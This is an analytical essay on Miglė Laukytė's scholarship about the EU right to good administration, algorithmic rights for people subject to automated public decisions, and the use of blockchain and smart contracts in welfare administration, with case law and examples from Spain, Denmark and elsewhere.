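# Miglė Laukytė on algorithmic rights and the right to good administration

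## The right to good administration and who can rely on it

Miglė Laukytė is associate professor in artificial intelligence and law at Pompeu Fabra University (UPF) in Barcelona. According to UPF, her main interest is how AI, robotics and similar technologies affect human rights and legal ideas such as personhood and autonomy. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, an expert body that advises the European Commission, lists her as a member for the 2022–2025 mandate. In her work on public administration, including a 2022 article on algorithmic rights, she asks whether technology strengthens citizens in their dealings with the state or makes them more dependent on it.

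Those dealings now often involve automated decisions, which are decisions about a person that a computer system makes, or largely shapes, for a public authority. Laukytė (2023), in *Blockchain and the Right to Good Administration*, cites the Spanish algorithm that allocates discounts on electricity bills to vulnerable families. A family refused by such a system will want to know why, and whether anyone will listen if the system has its income wrong. The family could ask the same of a decision made by a human official. In European law, both demands fall under the right to good administration, which is Laukytė's starting point.

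### What Article 41 contains

Article 41 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union sets out the right to good administration. The EU proclaimed the Charter in 2000, and it has had the same legal force as the EU treaties since 2009. Little of the article was new. In his commentary *Article 41*, the Oxford lawyer Paul Craig notes that the Charter's official explanations trace the article's first two paragraphs mainly to earlier judgments of the EU courts.

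Under the first paragraph, every person has the right to have their affairs handled "impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time". According to the case law of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, impartiality requires officials to be free of personal prejudice and the institution to offer enough guarantees to exclude any legitimate doubt about bias. Craig treats the first paragraph as a right that people can rely on by itself, because the second paragraph lists only what the right "includes" and so leaves room for other rights. One of these is the right to careful consideration of one's case, which can apply even where the law requires no formal hearing. An authority would therefore probably breach this right if it let a system decide on four items of data when a fifth relevant one would have changed the result, regardless of any hearing or explanation it gave.

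The second paragraph begins with the right to be heard before the authority takes "any individual measure" that would affect the person adversely. Companies have this right as well as people. Fink and Gentile (2023) write in *Article 41*, an essay on the provision's digital side, that the authority has to let the person speak during the procedure, consider what they say and reflect it in the reasons for the decision. Fink and Gentile leave open whether a human being must do the listening or an automated tool would be enough.

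The right covers only individual measures, so it gives nobody a say in making general rules. In *Good Administration and Administrative Procedures* (2005), the Barcelona administrative lawyer Juli Ponce called this a disappointing loophole. For automated decisions, the loophole is wider than it looks because an authority settles much of the outcome when it designs the system. At that stage there is no individual measure, so no one has a right to be heard.

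The next right is access to one's own file, subject to confidentiality and to professional and business secrecy. The EU courts developed this right in competition cases and then extended it to customs. Craig sees no reason to confine it to those fields.

The last item in the paragraph is the duty to give reasons, which must be clear enough for the person to judge whether the decision is sound and for a court to review it. Fink and Gentile imagine a traveller whom an officer turns away at the border because an AI system has labelled them a "security risk". An officer who cannot tell what produced the label can explain the refusal only by citing the system's output, which Fink and Gentile think fails the standard. Ponce, writing long before such systems were common, compared the official record and the stated reasons to a black box, meaning an aircraft's flight recorder and not, as in writing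 about AI now, a system that nobody can see into. The record and reasons let anyone, including a judge, find out what officials did well and what they overlooked.

The third paragraph obliges the EU to compensate for damage that its institutions or staff cause in their work. The Court awards compensation only for a sufficiently serious breach, one where the authority "manifestly and gravely disregarded the limits on its discretion". The Court has treated reasonable reliance on another authority's assessment as relevant to how serious a mistake is. Fink and Gentile worry that if it treated reliance on an AI system's recommendation the same way, people harmed by a bad recommendation would seldom win. The fourth paragraph lets anyone write to the EU institutions in any treaty language and get an answer in that language. Craig finds this right's connection with good administration rather indirect.

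Laukytė regroups these provisions into three principles (impartiality, fairness and timeliness) and four rights: to be heard, to information, to a remedy, and to choose the language of communication. By "remedy" she means the compensation in Article 41(3), not the right to go to court, which is in Article 47 of the Charter. Her right to information is deliberately broad, covering both the data an authority holds on a person and an explanation of its decision. This suits a citizen who faces a database and needs both, but it blurs a difference in Article 41, which allows secrecy to limit access to the file but places no such limit on the duty to give reasons. On this wording, an authority that relies on its software supplier's business secrets has a better case for withholding documents than for withholding an explanation, so someone contesting an automated decision would do well to distinguish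 the two.

Laukytė names the European Ombudsman as guarantor of the right, together with national counterparts such as Spain's Defensor del Pueblo. An ombudsman is an independent public office that investigates complaints of bad administration. In 1999 the European Ombudsman also drafted a Code of Good Administrative Behaviour, which the European Parliament approved with slight changes in 2001. The code turns the general right into specific rules for officials, who should acknowledge a letter within two weeks, decide within two months, and avoid brief or vague grounds for their decisions.

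"Guarantee" is a strong word, however, because the Ombudsman can investigate, recommend and report, but only a court can annul a decision. Ponce was surprised that Article 41 does not mention the office, which appears separately in Article 43. He also noticed that Article 41 gives every person the right to good administration, while Article 43 allows only EU citizens, and people or companies established in the EU, to complain to the Ombudsman. A visa applicant in Lagos or Lima therefore has the right but cannot pursue it through the Ombudsman.

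### Which authorities it binds

Article 41 covers the "institutions, bodies, offices and agencies of the Union", such as the European Commission. Read literally, it gives people no right against national and local offices, such as a tax office. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build on the article, because those offices make most of the decisions that matter in daily life. Laukytė reads it more broadly. In her account, the right also "reverberates" through the legislation of the member states, whose constitutions had laid its foundations before the Charter came into force.

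The Court of Justice has not been entirely consistent on this point. In *M.M.*, an Irish asylum case of 2012, it seemed to assume that the right to be heard in Article 41 applied to a national authority. More often it has followed the article's wording, most clearly in *R.N.N.S. and K.A.*, decided in November 2020. The Migration Law Clinic's *CJEU Judgment Visa Consultation and the Right to an Effective Remedy* (2020) describes how the Dutch authorities in that case refused two people visas because another member state had objected, without telling them which state it was or what the objection was.

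The Court held that Article 41 does not bind member states. But it also held, as Fink and Gentile report, that good administration is a general principle of EU law, which binds national authorities when they act under EU law. General principles are unwritten rules that judges have developed in their case law, and this one includes the duty to give reasons. Craig lists several judgments to the same effect, on both the right to be heard and the duty to give reasons.

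Laukytė's broad reading is therefore roughly right about the result when national offices act under EU law, including on visas, asylum and customs, but the right comes from the general principle, not from Article 41. The distinction can matter in practice. Fink and Gentile expect Article 41 to secure a hearing for travellers under the European Travel Information and Authorisation System, which partly automates decisions on who may enter the EU and whose rules provide only for an appeal after a refusal. But under the system's founding regulation a national unit refuses the application, so on the Court's literal reading the traveller would have to invoke the general principle instead.

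Neither route helps with a decision based only on national law, as many welfare decisions are. Such decisions are subject only to national protections, and Laukytė points to the constitutions of Spain, Italy and Lithuania. Ponce examined the Italian and Spanish constitutions more closely. The Italian constitution requires public offices to be impartial and to secure *buon andamento*, roughly the smooth running of business. The Italian Constitutional Court has derived from this a duty to gather the necessary information and balance the relevant factors before deciding. The Spanish constitution requires objectivity and efficiency and forbids arbitrariness, but Ponce wrote in 2005 that good administration was not yet an established paradigm in Spanish law.

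These provisions are instructions to the administration. Statutes and courts can turn them into claims that a person can enforce, as Spanish legislation had already done in many cases for the duty to give reasons. How far they have done so will differ from country to country, and a list of constitutional articles is not enough to establish it. "Reflected in many constitutions" is a fair description of values, but it is too strong if it means that a citizen refused a purely national benefit has the equivalent of Article 41 everywhere in the EU.

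### Whether the right comes from the duty

That the constitutions lay down duties is less awkward for Laukytė than it might seem, because she holds that the duty comes first.

Laukytė builds here on two accounts of good administration. Jaime Rodríguez-Arana, a Spanish administrative lawyer whom she quotes several times, puts "a real individual, a person" at the centre of administrative law, replacing the inert and defenceless subject of older theory. For him, the public interest is the reason for having an administration. Ponce focuses on discretion, the freedom a statute leaves officials to choose among several lawful options. Traditional administrative law enforced the limits of that freedom and treated the choice within them as politics. Ponce wants the law to cover the quality of the choice as well, and he sees good procedure as the way to improve it, which means hearing people, weighing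 the relevant factors and explaining the result.

Ponce concludes from Article 41 that public authorities have a legal duty to put themselves in the best position to make appropriate decisions. Laukytė says she inverts this deduction. She asks whether a state could count as democratic without guaranteeing its citizens good administration through working mechanisms and not only declarations, and she takes the answer to be no. She concludes that a duty of good administration comes with democracy itself, and that the right emerges from that duty, with origins "as old as democratic institutions themselves".

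Laukytė's and Ponce's views are closer than the word "invert" suggests. Ponce writes that the right implies "confirmation of the existence of a legal duty", so the duty must already exist. Earlier in the same article, he finds it in the Italian and Spanish constitutions and in the Court's case law, all of which predate the Charter. Laukytė's addition is the claim that the duty belongs to democracy as such, regardless of what a given legal system has written down.

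If that is correct, the narrow wording of Article 41 would matter much less, since the article would only record a duty that a Lithuanian municipality or a Canadian ministry has anyway. An authority also could not escape the duty by handing a decision over to software, because the duty would come with being a democratic authority, however it makes its decisions.

Laukytė herself discusses the obvious difficulty, the United States. The US Constitution forbids the government to deprive anyone of "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law". Ponce explains that this protection is purely defensive and covers only people who have an entitlement, meaning something the law already grants them. Food stamps qualify because the statute entitles everyone who meets its conditions, and the Supreme Court treats such benefits as a form of property. Where officials have unfettered discretion,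 there is no entitlement, so due process gives no protection. The general statute on federal procedure fills little of this gap, because Ponce found that it contains almost nothing on informal procedures, which he put at roughly 90 percent of the total.

Laukytė accepts that Americans have no right to good administration, but looks for the idea in Supreme Court judgments and finds little evidence of it. In *United States v. L.A. Tucker Truck Lines* (1952), the Court invoked "orderly procedure and good administration" to require that people raise their objections while the agency can still correct itself, which places a burden on the citizen. In a 1942 labour case, the Court called it essential to handle complaints as quickly as good administration allows. Laukytė connects this with the right to be heard, though the remark concerns speed.

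Her example from trade law is better. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, a state that wants to restrict imports as a safeguard must first let importers and exporters present their evidence, and must publish reasoned conclusions. Evidently, rules outside the European right to good administration can also require hearings and reasons, but states agreed to these as specific obligations for the benefit of traders.

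The American case counts against the last step of the argument. If a democracy can acknowledge some duty of good administration without giving individuals a general right to it, the duty alone does not create the right. Laukytė could reply that the United States is to that extent less democratic, but that would make the right part of the definition of democracy rather than a consequence of it. A duty also need not give any individual a right. Governments owe many duties, such as prudent budgeting, to the public at large, and no single taxpayer can enforce them. To derive a right to good administration, one has to show that the authority owes that duty to each person whose case it decides. Rodríguez-Arana's insistence on the individual suggests why it might, and this is probably the best way to repair the argument as a matter of political morality. In law, a legislature or court still has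 to recognise the right, as the Court of Justice did for the two visa applicants in the Netherlands.

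## Enfeeblement, empowerment and the case for algorithmic rights

*Averting Enfeeblement and Fostering Empowerment*, Laukytė's 2022 article in *Computer Law & Security Review*, connects the right to good administration with AI. In writing on AI risk, enfeeblement means that people lose the ability to understand, decide and act for themselves as they come to depend on AI. Empowerment is the opposite, in which people become better able to understand, use and enforce their rights. The article's subtitle names the proposed remedy, algorithmic rights, which are the rights of people subject to algorithmic decisions by public authorities. Legal scholars have since cited the article for the view that the law must change to preserve individual rights under automation.

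Laukytė's case for algorithmic rights can be reconstructed in three steps: dependence on automated decisions weakens people, legal rights can prevent that, and good administration is the proper legal basis for those rights. Her 2023 conference paper, *Understanding Freedom in the Age of Machines*, shows how she thinks rights can counter dependence. In it, she asks whether people can exercise freedom by choosing not to use a technology, and finds three existing rights that protect this choice to some degree. These are not the 2022 article's list of algorithmic rights, but they are specific enough to test the reasoning on a real procedure.

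### Who becomes weaker

Laukytė worries mostly about the citizen. She takes the term "digital slavery" from a 2020 article by Chisnall, who describes a citizen having to go along with an online government system without being able to see its logic or assumptions. For Chisnall, the harm is the "inability to think, decide and act on one's own volition", which is very close to enfeeblement. The comparison with slavery is overdrawn, though, because the citizen can appeal, sue or write to an ombudsman, and the case for algorithmic rights relies on this.

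Laukytė suspects that an official who supervises the system may simply legitimise its decisions. Such an official still has formal authority over the case but no longer exercises any judgment.

People who depend on automated systems can lose an ability, such as knowing how to assess a claim for benefits. They can also lose their position in the procedure, when they are as capable as before but have no chance to use what they know. Loss of ability is more plausible for officials, because someone who used to assess claims every day and now confirms results gets far less practice. A claimant who applies once in ten years had little skill to lose. Laukytė's paper contains no measurements of people's abilities before and after automation, so the claim that dependence erodes skill is still a hypothesis. The claim that it weakens people's position is much stronger, because a person who cannot find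 out why a system refused them is worse placed to contest the refusal, however capable they are.

### Three rights not to deal with a machine

Laukytė starts from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between negative freedom, a space in which nobody interferes with a person, and positive freedom, in which people are the source of their own actions. She looks for the space where the state, employers and others may not interfere by digital means. She thinks this space is very small, but "better than nothing at all".

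Her first right comes from Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can assert this right against any organisation that makes such decisions about them, including a public authority. Of the rights in Article 41 of the Charter, it is closest to the right to be heard, because it may give a person someone to address. Laukytė does not connect it with Article 41 herself.

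Laukytė acknowledges that the right leaves a gap, because officials can still use automated tools to reach a decision that is formally their own. She calls the difference "procedural 'makeup'". She also rejects the assumption that involving a human makes a decision better. The Court of Justice narrowed the gap in December 2023, when it ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the organisation that receives the score draws strongly on it.

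Article 22 of the GDPR makes exceptions that allow fully automated decisions where the person consents, a contract makes them necessary, or EU or national law authorises them. With consent or a contract, the person can at least demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, as it will for most public bodies, the GDPR requires only "suitable measures" to protect the person, without listing them. People therefore have the least definite protection against the state, even though they cannot leave it for a competitor.

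The second right, the right to disconnect, lets employees ignore work messages outside working hours. Laukytė notes that several EU countries have adopted it, although no EU legislation establishes it. It applies between employee and employer, gives a citizen no claim against an authority, and has no counterpart in Article 41.

The third is the right not to deal with government agencies digitally, which Laukytė finds in Spain's Law 39/2015 on administrative procedure. Individuals may choose whether to communicate with a public body electronically, unless they are obliged to. The closest parallel in Article 41 is the right to choose the language of communication. Both rights concern how a person can communicate with an authority, and they matter most to people whom the standard method would exclude.

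### A refused rent subsidy

Conticelli (2026), in *Administrative Decisions Affecting Individuals*, uses a hypothetical case to show how fully automated welfare adjudication can erode the right to be heard, the duty to give reasons and meaningful human oversight. A similar case shows what Laukytė's three rights would achieve. Suppose a woman in Seville applies for a rent subsidy. The system counts a one-off back payment as her monthly wage and rejects her application because that figure is too high.

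She might first invoke Article 22 of the GDPR, which, unlike Article 41, covers national benefits. But the agency can reply that Spanish law authorises automated administrative action. Under Law 40/2015, the agency must designate in advance who is responsible for specifying, supervising and, where appropriate, auditing the system, and which body is responsible for it when someone challenges a decision. She therefore knows where to challenge the refusal, but an official who sees only the same income figure will probably confirm it.

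She could also avoid the website and apply at a counter, but the clerk would type her details into the same system, which would make the same mistake. The right to disconnect doesn't help her, because applying on paper changes how she communicates with the agency but not how the agency decides.

She needs to see the income figure, learn that it was the reason for the refusal and correct it, preferably before the agency decides. Good administration covers these needs through access to the file, the duty to give reasons and the right to be heard. The agency may well keep using a computer for the arithmetic. Her case suggests that good administration is a better basis for algorithmic rights than freedom from technology, because it concerns how an authority treats a person rather than which tools it uses.

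### When the service exists only online

The value of being free not to use a technology depends on how good the alternative is. If the only application form for the rent subsidy is online, the woman in Seville can't refuse to use it without giving up the subsidy. Laukytė recognizes this difficulty, and says the Spanish right is conditional, more like a privilege the government grants, and so does little about the digital divide.

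The right is stronger than she suggests. She mistranslates the Spanish provision as letting the public body change, at any time, the means of communication that a person has chosen. The Spanish text gives this power to the person. Under it, the means may be changed *por aquella*, and the feminine singular *aquella* must refer to *la persona*, not the plural *Administraciones Públicas*. Agencies can require electronic communication by regulation, but only for particular procedures and for groups of people who have been shown to have the necessary access.

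This limit has had some effect. In July 2023 Spain's Supreme Court annulled a ministerial order requiring all income-tax payers to file online. By the end of the year, the government had changed the tax legislation so that it could impose the requirement, provided that the tax office offers personal help to those who need it. Legislation could therefore override the right, and a right to good administration with constitutional rank might have given people more protection. Even so, the condition attached to the new rule is useful, because people who cannot manage the form may need help more than a paper version of it.

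EU policy has concentrated on getting people online. *Digitalisation of Public Administration in Europe* describes a 2022 EU declaration that promises online access to key public services through a voluntary digital identity. Online access helps people who live far from a public office. But the digital identity is hardly voluntary where people can't use a service without it, and nobody can enforce the declaration in court because it is a political commitment.

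Laukytė overstates how many people need an offline route. She writes that only 20 percent of Greek households have an internet connection, when the true share was already above 80 percent. But people without a connection are still entitled to public services, and many who have one cannot manage a complicated application. For both groups, as she says, the right to avoid digital channels is mainly a way of being included.

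It is less clear that avoiding technology prevents enfeeblement. A man who never uses the tax website does not learn how it works, and may come to depend on his daughter or a paid adviser. If an official helped him through it, he might manage alone the following year. Laukytė makes a good case that people should be able to choose whether to use the technology, but having that choice does not necessarily make them more capable.

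### Whether a right that few people use can empower anyone

To use a right against an automated decision, a person has to notice that a system was involved, know that the right exists, ask in time, understand the answer and then contest the decision. People who depend on benefits often have the least time and money for this. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, observe that individual rights in privacy law have long placed an unreasonable burden on the average person. They warn of a "transparency fallacy", in which information about an algorithm gives people the illusion of a remedy but little actual help. They think meaningful information about algorithms is more feasible to provide than most people assume, and that this makes the problem worse because authorities could provide plenty of it without changing anything.

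The litigation record is more encouraging. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies disputes over automated government benefits by how much of the evidence the challengers could see and how the dispute ended. Challengers succeeded in all seven of the listed disputes in which they had full access. In one of these, *Bauserman*, people whom Michigan's MiDAS system had wrongly accused of unemployment fraud obtained $20 million. In Indiana, challengers to welfare automation had no access to the evidence and lost.

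These cases do not prove that access produces success. They are prominent disputes, and in some the evidence came out late. *Beyond Explanation* counts Robodebt, the Australian scheme that raised false welfare debts from averaged incomes, as a success with full access. But the Royal Commission that exposed its workings reported in 2023, about three years after the government had abandoned the scheme. The classification of SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud, as a full-access case is also doubtful, since the court in The Hague ruled against the system in 2020 partly because the state would not disclose the risk model. In California, unemployment claimants got mass lockouts from their accounts reversed without any access.

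The cases show that a right can protect people who never use it. When Oregon discontinued its child-welfare algorithm and Poland abolished its profiling of the unemployed, everyone those systems would have assessed benefited, whether or not they had complained. Article 22 of the GDPR can work similarly. Laukytė calls it a right to object, but in the SCHUFA case the Court of Justice described it as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person does not invoke it.

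This protects people, but empowering them takes more. A jobseeker in Poland is safer without the profiling system but no better able to understand or contest the next one. Algorithmic rights could therefore prevent much of the harm of automated decisions even if only a few determined claimants, lawyers and regulators used them. To empower people generally, authorities would have to provide what people need to understand and contest a decision without waiting for a request. For example, every refusal letter could include the income figure, the rule and the name of someone who can correct a mistake. The woman in Seville could use such a letter even if she had never heard of algorithmic rights.

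### How far good administration can carry the new rights

A right to good administration has the advantage of covering any technology. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, has published an essay that proposes adding a "tech-agnostic" right to good administration, modelled on Article 41, to the Dutch constitution. Dutch courts have already used general principles of good administration to check algorithmic decisions, and the essay argues that writing them into the constitution would strengthen citizens' position. Such a clause would also cover purely national benefits, and it would apply to a crude income calculation as much as to machine learning, so nobody would first have to argue about whether the agency's software counts as AI.

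Without such a clause, much depends on what courts can do with the existing text. *Resh(AI)ping good administration*, a post on the University of Bristol's law blog, asks whether the general wording of Article 41(1) is enough to adapt the right to AI or whether legislation is necessary, and refers to Laukytė's 2022 article for discussion. The answer probably depends on the right in question. A court could easily extend the duty to give reasons to automated refusals, because it would be applying an existing duty to new facts. It would have more trouble deriving a right to a human decision-maker from impartiality, fairness and timeliness, because an agency could answer that its system has no personal prejudices and decides in seconds. A right to an offline channel would be even harder to derive from those requirements, and Spain created one by statute.

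Legislation could fill those gaps, but the right to good administration would still only partly address enfeeblement. It governs how an authority treats the person whose case it decides, so it can restore that person's position in the procedure. It does not entitle anyone to demand that officials keep their skills or that citizens learn new ones. An agency could satisfy Article 41 by hearing every applicant and explaining every refusal, yet employ no one who could still decide a case if the system failed.

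## A test case: blockchain in public services

In her 2023 article, Laukytė examines whether blockchain would strengthen or weaken each part of the right to good administration. She concludes that it could do either. Her examples are more useful than this conclusion because they are specific enough to show what determines the effect.

### How a shared record works

A blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers, called nodes, hold in identical copies. The nodes check new transactions against agreed rules and add them in blocks. Each block includes a hash, a short code computed from the contents of the block before it. If someone alters an old entry, the hash in the next block no longer matches, and the other nodes can see that. A forger would therefore have to redo every later block, so the newest entries are the easiest to change. Laukytė writes, incorrectly, that the forger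 would have to work backwards to the first block.

Anyone can run a node on a permissionless blockchain such as Bitcoin's. On a permissioned one, an authority decides who takes part, and Laukytė acknowledges that this authority might also alter the record.

Some blockchains also hold smart contracts, which are programs that carry out a transaction automatically once set conditions are met. A landlord's smart contract could send the tenant the door code as soon as the first month's rent arrives.

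Laukytė borrows a distinction from Ølnes, Ubacht and Janssen's *Blockchain in government* (2017). Governance by blockchain means using the technology for the work of government, such as keeping a land register. Governance of blockchain means deciding how to build and run it, including who may read the record and who may add to it. For example, when a woman registers her newborn baby, one design only lets her read what the hospital has submitted. Another design, using the same technology, gives her a part in the procedure by letting her enter the data herself for the hospital and the registry to confirm.

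### An application for an electricity discount

Laukytė's main example is the discount on electricity bills for vulnerable families. In Spain, a program called BOSCO, the subject of long litigation, already checks eligibility for the discount without a blockchain. If the authority recorded every step of an application on a blockchain that the applicant and the Ombudsman could read, the applicant could see how far her application had got. If the authority was inclined to refuse it, she could also see how and by when to put her case. The authority would have to record a refusal as a transaction, so the blockchain would show if it had refused her without a hearing. Laukytė expects such a refusal to alert the authority's own auditors as well as the Ombudsman.

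A smart contract could go further and block the refusal until an official had logged the hearing. In *Smart Contracts for Government Processes*, Krogsbøll, Borre and colleagues describe a prototype they built with the Danish municipality of Syddjurs to do this kind of thing. It handles compensation for parents who lose earnings because they care at home for a child with a long-term illness. The caseworker logs each step the law requires, such as obtaining documents, and the contract accepts no decision until the log is complete. A parent's appeal interrupts the process, and the municipality must then review its decision. If the municipality upholds it, the case goes to the national Appeals Board, which can order the municipality to repeat steps or overrule it directly in the contract.

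The prototype ran only on a local test chain, but it suggests that Laukytė's idea is technically feasible. It is less certain how much it would help. The Appeals Board had found that municipalities commonly decided these cases on too little information and justified their decisions poorly. The contract can stop a caseworker from deciding before the documents are in, but it cannot check whether the documents support the decision.

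Syddjurs saw no pressing problem that the blockchain solved. An ordinary computer system under a central authority could enforce the same steps. The municipality worried most that the secret keys controlling the contract might leak, because it would then permanently lose control of its casework and payments.

Krogsbøll and colleagues point out that Danes generally trust their authorities, so this verdict may not hold everywhere. A claimant who suspects an office of tampering with her file has more reason to want a record that the office cannot rewrite, but a blockchain provides one only if the office does not control all the nodes. Laukytė imagines the Ombudsman reading the record, but to have independent evidence, the Ombudsman would need to run a node and keep a copy. Even then, an entry saying that a hearing took place would not prove that it did, or that anyone considered what the applicant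 said, which the right to be heard also requires.

### When the code ends the discount

Laukytė's counter-example concerns the same discount. A family receives it because it has many children, and a smart contract ends it on the day one of them comes of age. The family may still qualify because its income is low, but the discount stops before the family can say so. The family then has to reapply and pay full price while it waits, even though it was entitled to the discount all along.

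Laukytė calls her example "a speculation and a hypothetical situation" because, she says, social welfare had not yet been subject to smart contracts or blockchain. That claim was too broad. OECD OPSI's *The Child Package* describes a scheme for children from low-income households that the Dutch municipality of Zuidhorn launched in November 2017, "based on the principles of Blockchain". Parents use a QR code to pay for children's products at local businesses. North Sea Region's *Interview on the Groninger Stadjerspas* describes another blockchain-based service, for people on minimum income in Groningen. But both are voucher schemes rather than code that ends a family's entitlement, so her example is still hypothetical.

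Most of the harm in this example would also occur if an ordinary database stopped the discount on the child's birthday. The authority knows that date years ahead, so it could write to the family two months before and keep the discount running until it had considered the reply. A smart contract could include the same steps. The family in the example wrongly loses the discount because the contract's programmers treated one ground for it as the only ground.

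Laukytė also suggests linking the blockchains of the tax and welfare authorities so that each can use the other's data. This might solve the problem, because the contract could then check the family's income before ending the discount. But a family whose income the tax office had recorded wrongly would still need a hearing.

Blockchain also makes the code hard to stop. The chapter *Blockchain and public administration* argues generally that immutability and perfect enforceability create friction with the safeguards of administrative law. An official who learns that a decision may be wrong can normally hold it back while someone reviews it. Programmers can build a way to intervene into a smart contract, as they did for the Danish Appeals Board, so Laukytė's claim that nobody can interfere with one once it runs is too strong. But whoever can intervene has to be trusted, and removing the need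 for trust was the main reason to use a blockchain. Krogsbøll and colleagues leave this conflict as an open research problem. The contract should be outside the government's control while it runs, yet someone must be able to change it when the law changes or the code produces an unlawful result.

### Information, reasons and remedy

Laukytė thinks the right to information is perhaps the easiest to satisfy. People could look up their records at any time through a digital gateway. She also expects the data to be better, because the nodes of several public bodies would have to agree on each entry.

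That second benefit is doubtful. Agreement among nodes can establish that an entry follows the system's rules, but if the tax office enters a wrong income figure, as in the case of the woman in Seville, the other nodes will still accept it and the blockchain will preserve the mistake. Laukytė herself says that blockchain in land registers guarantees that a title is authentic but not that it is accurate. Similarly, the EU provision reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 45l Requirements for qualified electronic ledgers* (2024) requires a "qualified" ledger to establish the origin and order of its records and to make any later change detectable, but does not require the records to be true.

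Laukytė claims little about the duty to give reasons. A blockchain cannot explain a decision, but it can record that the authority explained it, and when. This would help against delay and against authorities that come up with better reasons only after someone has sued. It would not help against vague reasons. Krogsbøll and colleagues thought it unlikely that automated methods could detect a poorly justified decision. A language model could now flag a refusal that does not address a document in the file, but this would not require a blockchain.

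The right to remedy, which for Laukytė means compensation, works in much the same way. The record would show which office had the claim and when it had to respond. It could also show how long the large family had paid the full price for electricity. The family would still have to establish that the authority was liable, which a log of dates cannot do on its own.

### Supervision and two-way empowerment

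Laukytė acknowledges several risks. The authority might fail to update the record, and an applicant who relied on it could miss a deadline. The applicant might also not understand the record. In a nationwide system with many nodes and millions of users, updates could also be slow.

The first of these problems weakens the discount example, because a missing entry could mean either that nobody held a hearing or that an official held one and forgot to log it. Legislation could settle the matter by treating an unlogged hearing as one that never took place, which would give the authority a strong reason to keep the record up to date.

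Somebody also has to supervise the record, since an automatic alert for every irregular refusal is of little use if nobody has time to read them. Laukytė calls this supervision an "enormous task" for which the Ombudsman might need more staff, money and technical means.

Laukytė knew of no work on how citizens could use blockchain to make public administration more transparent and accountable, because most of the debate was about how governments could use it to assist citizens. She writes that it is always the administration that shapes how the two sides deal with each other. In her view, real empowerment requires citizens to use the technology too, to understand their rights and hold authorities to account.

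Laukytė does not work out what such a system would look like, but the Danish prototype gives some idea. An applicant has some power over the procedure if she can add a document, or lodge an appeal that stops the process until someone reviews it, but if she can only watch her file move, she still depends on the authority to act. Zuidhorn's vouchers, by contrast, restrict what parents can buy. According to OECD OPSI, residents liked being unable to spend the money on other things, such as groceries. Even if they did, the code lets the municipality control the parents without giving them any new power over the municipality.

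Two-way access would also need legal support. The blockchain may permanently record an applicant's objection, but the authority can still ignore it unless the law requires an answer. If the applicant needs a paid adviser to read the record, the record will do little to counter enfeeblement.

### Permanence and data protection law

Under the GDPR, people can have wrong data about them corrected and, in some circumstances, have data erased. These rights are hard to apply to data in a record that nobody can change. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, adopted draft guidelines on this problem in April 2025 and the final version on 7 July 2026. Some respondents to the consultation objected to the draft's position on erasure and its preference for permissioned blockchains. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) attributed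 most of the criticism to misunderstandings of the GDPR or to matters outside its remit, and it changed little in the guidelines beyond terminology.

Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), an organisation cannot excuse a breach of the GDPR by saying that compliance is technically impossible. It has to plan for correction and erasure when it designs the system. A later transaction can sometimes correct an earlier one by cancelling it, although the earlier one stays visible. The woman in Seville might not mind this if every office reading the record also noticed the correction, since the old entry would prove that the agency had used the wrong income.

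Erasure is harder. The GDPR lets public authorities keep data they need for their official tasks, so an applicant could seldom have a current file erased, but the authority must delete or anonymise the data once it no longer needs them. The EDPB therefore advises keeping personal data in a separate database. If anything has to go on the blockchain, it should be only a proof that the data existed, such as a hash made with a secret key. If the hash were made without a key, anyone could compute the hashes of likely monthly incomes until one matched. When the authority no longer needs the data, it deletes them and the key, and the hash left on the blockchain should no longer identify anyone.

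The Danish prototype also kept the data in the municipality's database and put only a hash on the blockchain, so that parents could check that their file contained what they had submitted. This protects privacy, but the authority still controls the file. If the authority loses or deletes it, the applicant can't prove what she submitted with the hash alone. She would also need her own copy and the key.

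The EDPB's preference for permissioned blockchains has a similar drawback. A permissioned blockchain makes clear who is responsible for the data, but as Krogsbøll and colleagues observe, it also returns control to the government. The EDPB does allow a group of bodies, which could include the Ombudsman, to run one together. Few benefits offices are likely to do this, because they would have to document why they need a blockchain when an ordinary database with a log copied daily to the Ombudsman would do nearly as much. *Blockchain in government* criticised the technology's "often exaggerated benefits" in 2017 and argued for starting from what the administration needs.

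In its guidelines, the EDPB accepts that running a smart contract can amount to an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. If so, the person affected must be able to obtain human intervention and contest the decision, even after the contract has run and whatever the blockchain records. The large family could use this to get its discount back, but the right to be heard should have protected it before it lost the discount. An authority might also invoke the looser rule for decisions that legislation authorises. The guidelines do not discuss that rule, and they are not binding law.

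### What carries over to AI systems

Laukytė means her approach to apply to AI as well, and much of the argument does. An AI system that withdraws a benefit immediately leaves as little time for a hearing as a smart contract does, and the solution is again to give notice before the decision takes effect. An accurate log of the system's inputs can still contain a wrong income figure. The Ombudsman would need staff who understand the system, and citizens would need a way to act on what they see.

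The duty to give reasons is harder to meet with AI. A smart contract follows a rule that someone wrote, so the authority can tell the family that the discount ended because a child turned eighteen. A model that has learned from past cases may contain no such rule for the authority to cite.

As the EDPB describes it, blockchain conflicts with correction and erasure because its records are permanent. AI systems can have almost the opposite problem, because an authority can retrain or replace a model whenever it likes. The version it used to refuse a family in March may be gone when the family appeals in June. A record of which version and data the authority used would help the family, provided the authority could not quietly alter it. That may be a better use for Laukytė's shared record than tracking applications, which an ordinary database can do.

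## Are new rights needed, and are individual rights enough?

One objection to Laukytė's algorithmic rights is that people already have the rights they need, because existing law applies whether an official or a computer refuses them something. Another is that individual rights, old or new, come too late when one faulty system refuses thousands of people.

### What people can already demand

An authority that uses AI within the scope of EU law is still bound by Article 41 or the general principle behind it. In *Citizens' Right to Information and the Principle of Good Administration*, Høgenhaug and Motzfeldt infer from the Court of Justice's case law that when AI supports an official's decision, the authority would probably have to show the person affected, before deciding, what kinds of data it fed into the system and what result it got. Both belong to the facts of the case, and the person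 may be able to correct them. In its reasons for the decision, the authority would probably also have to explain how the system works and which criteria the system applied.

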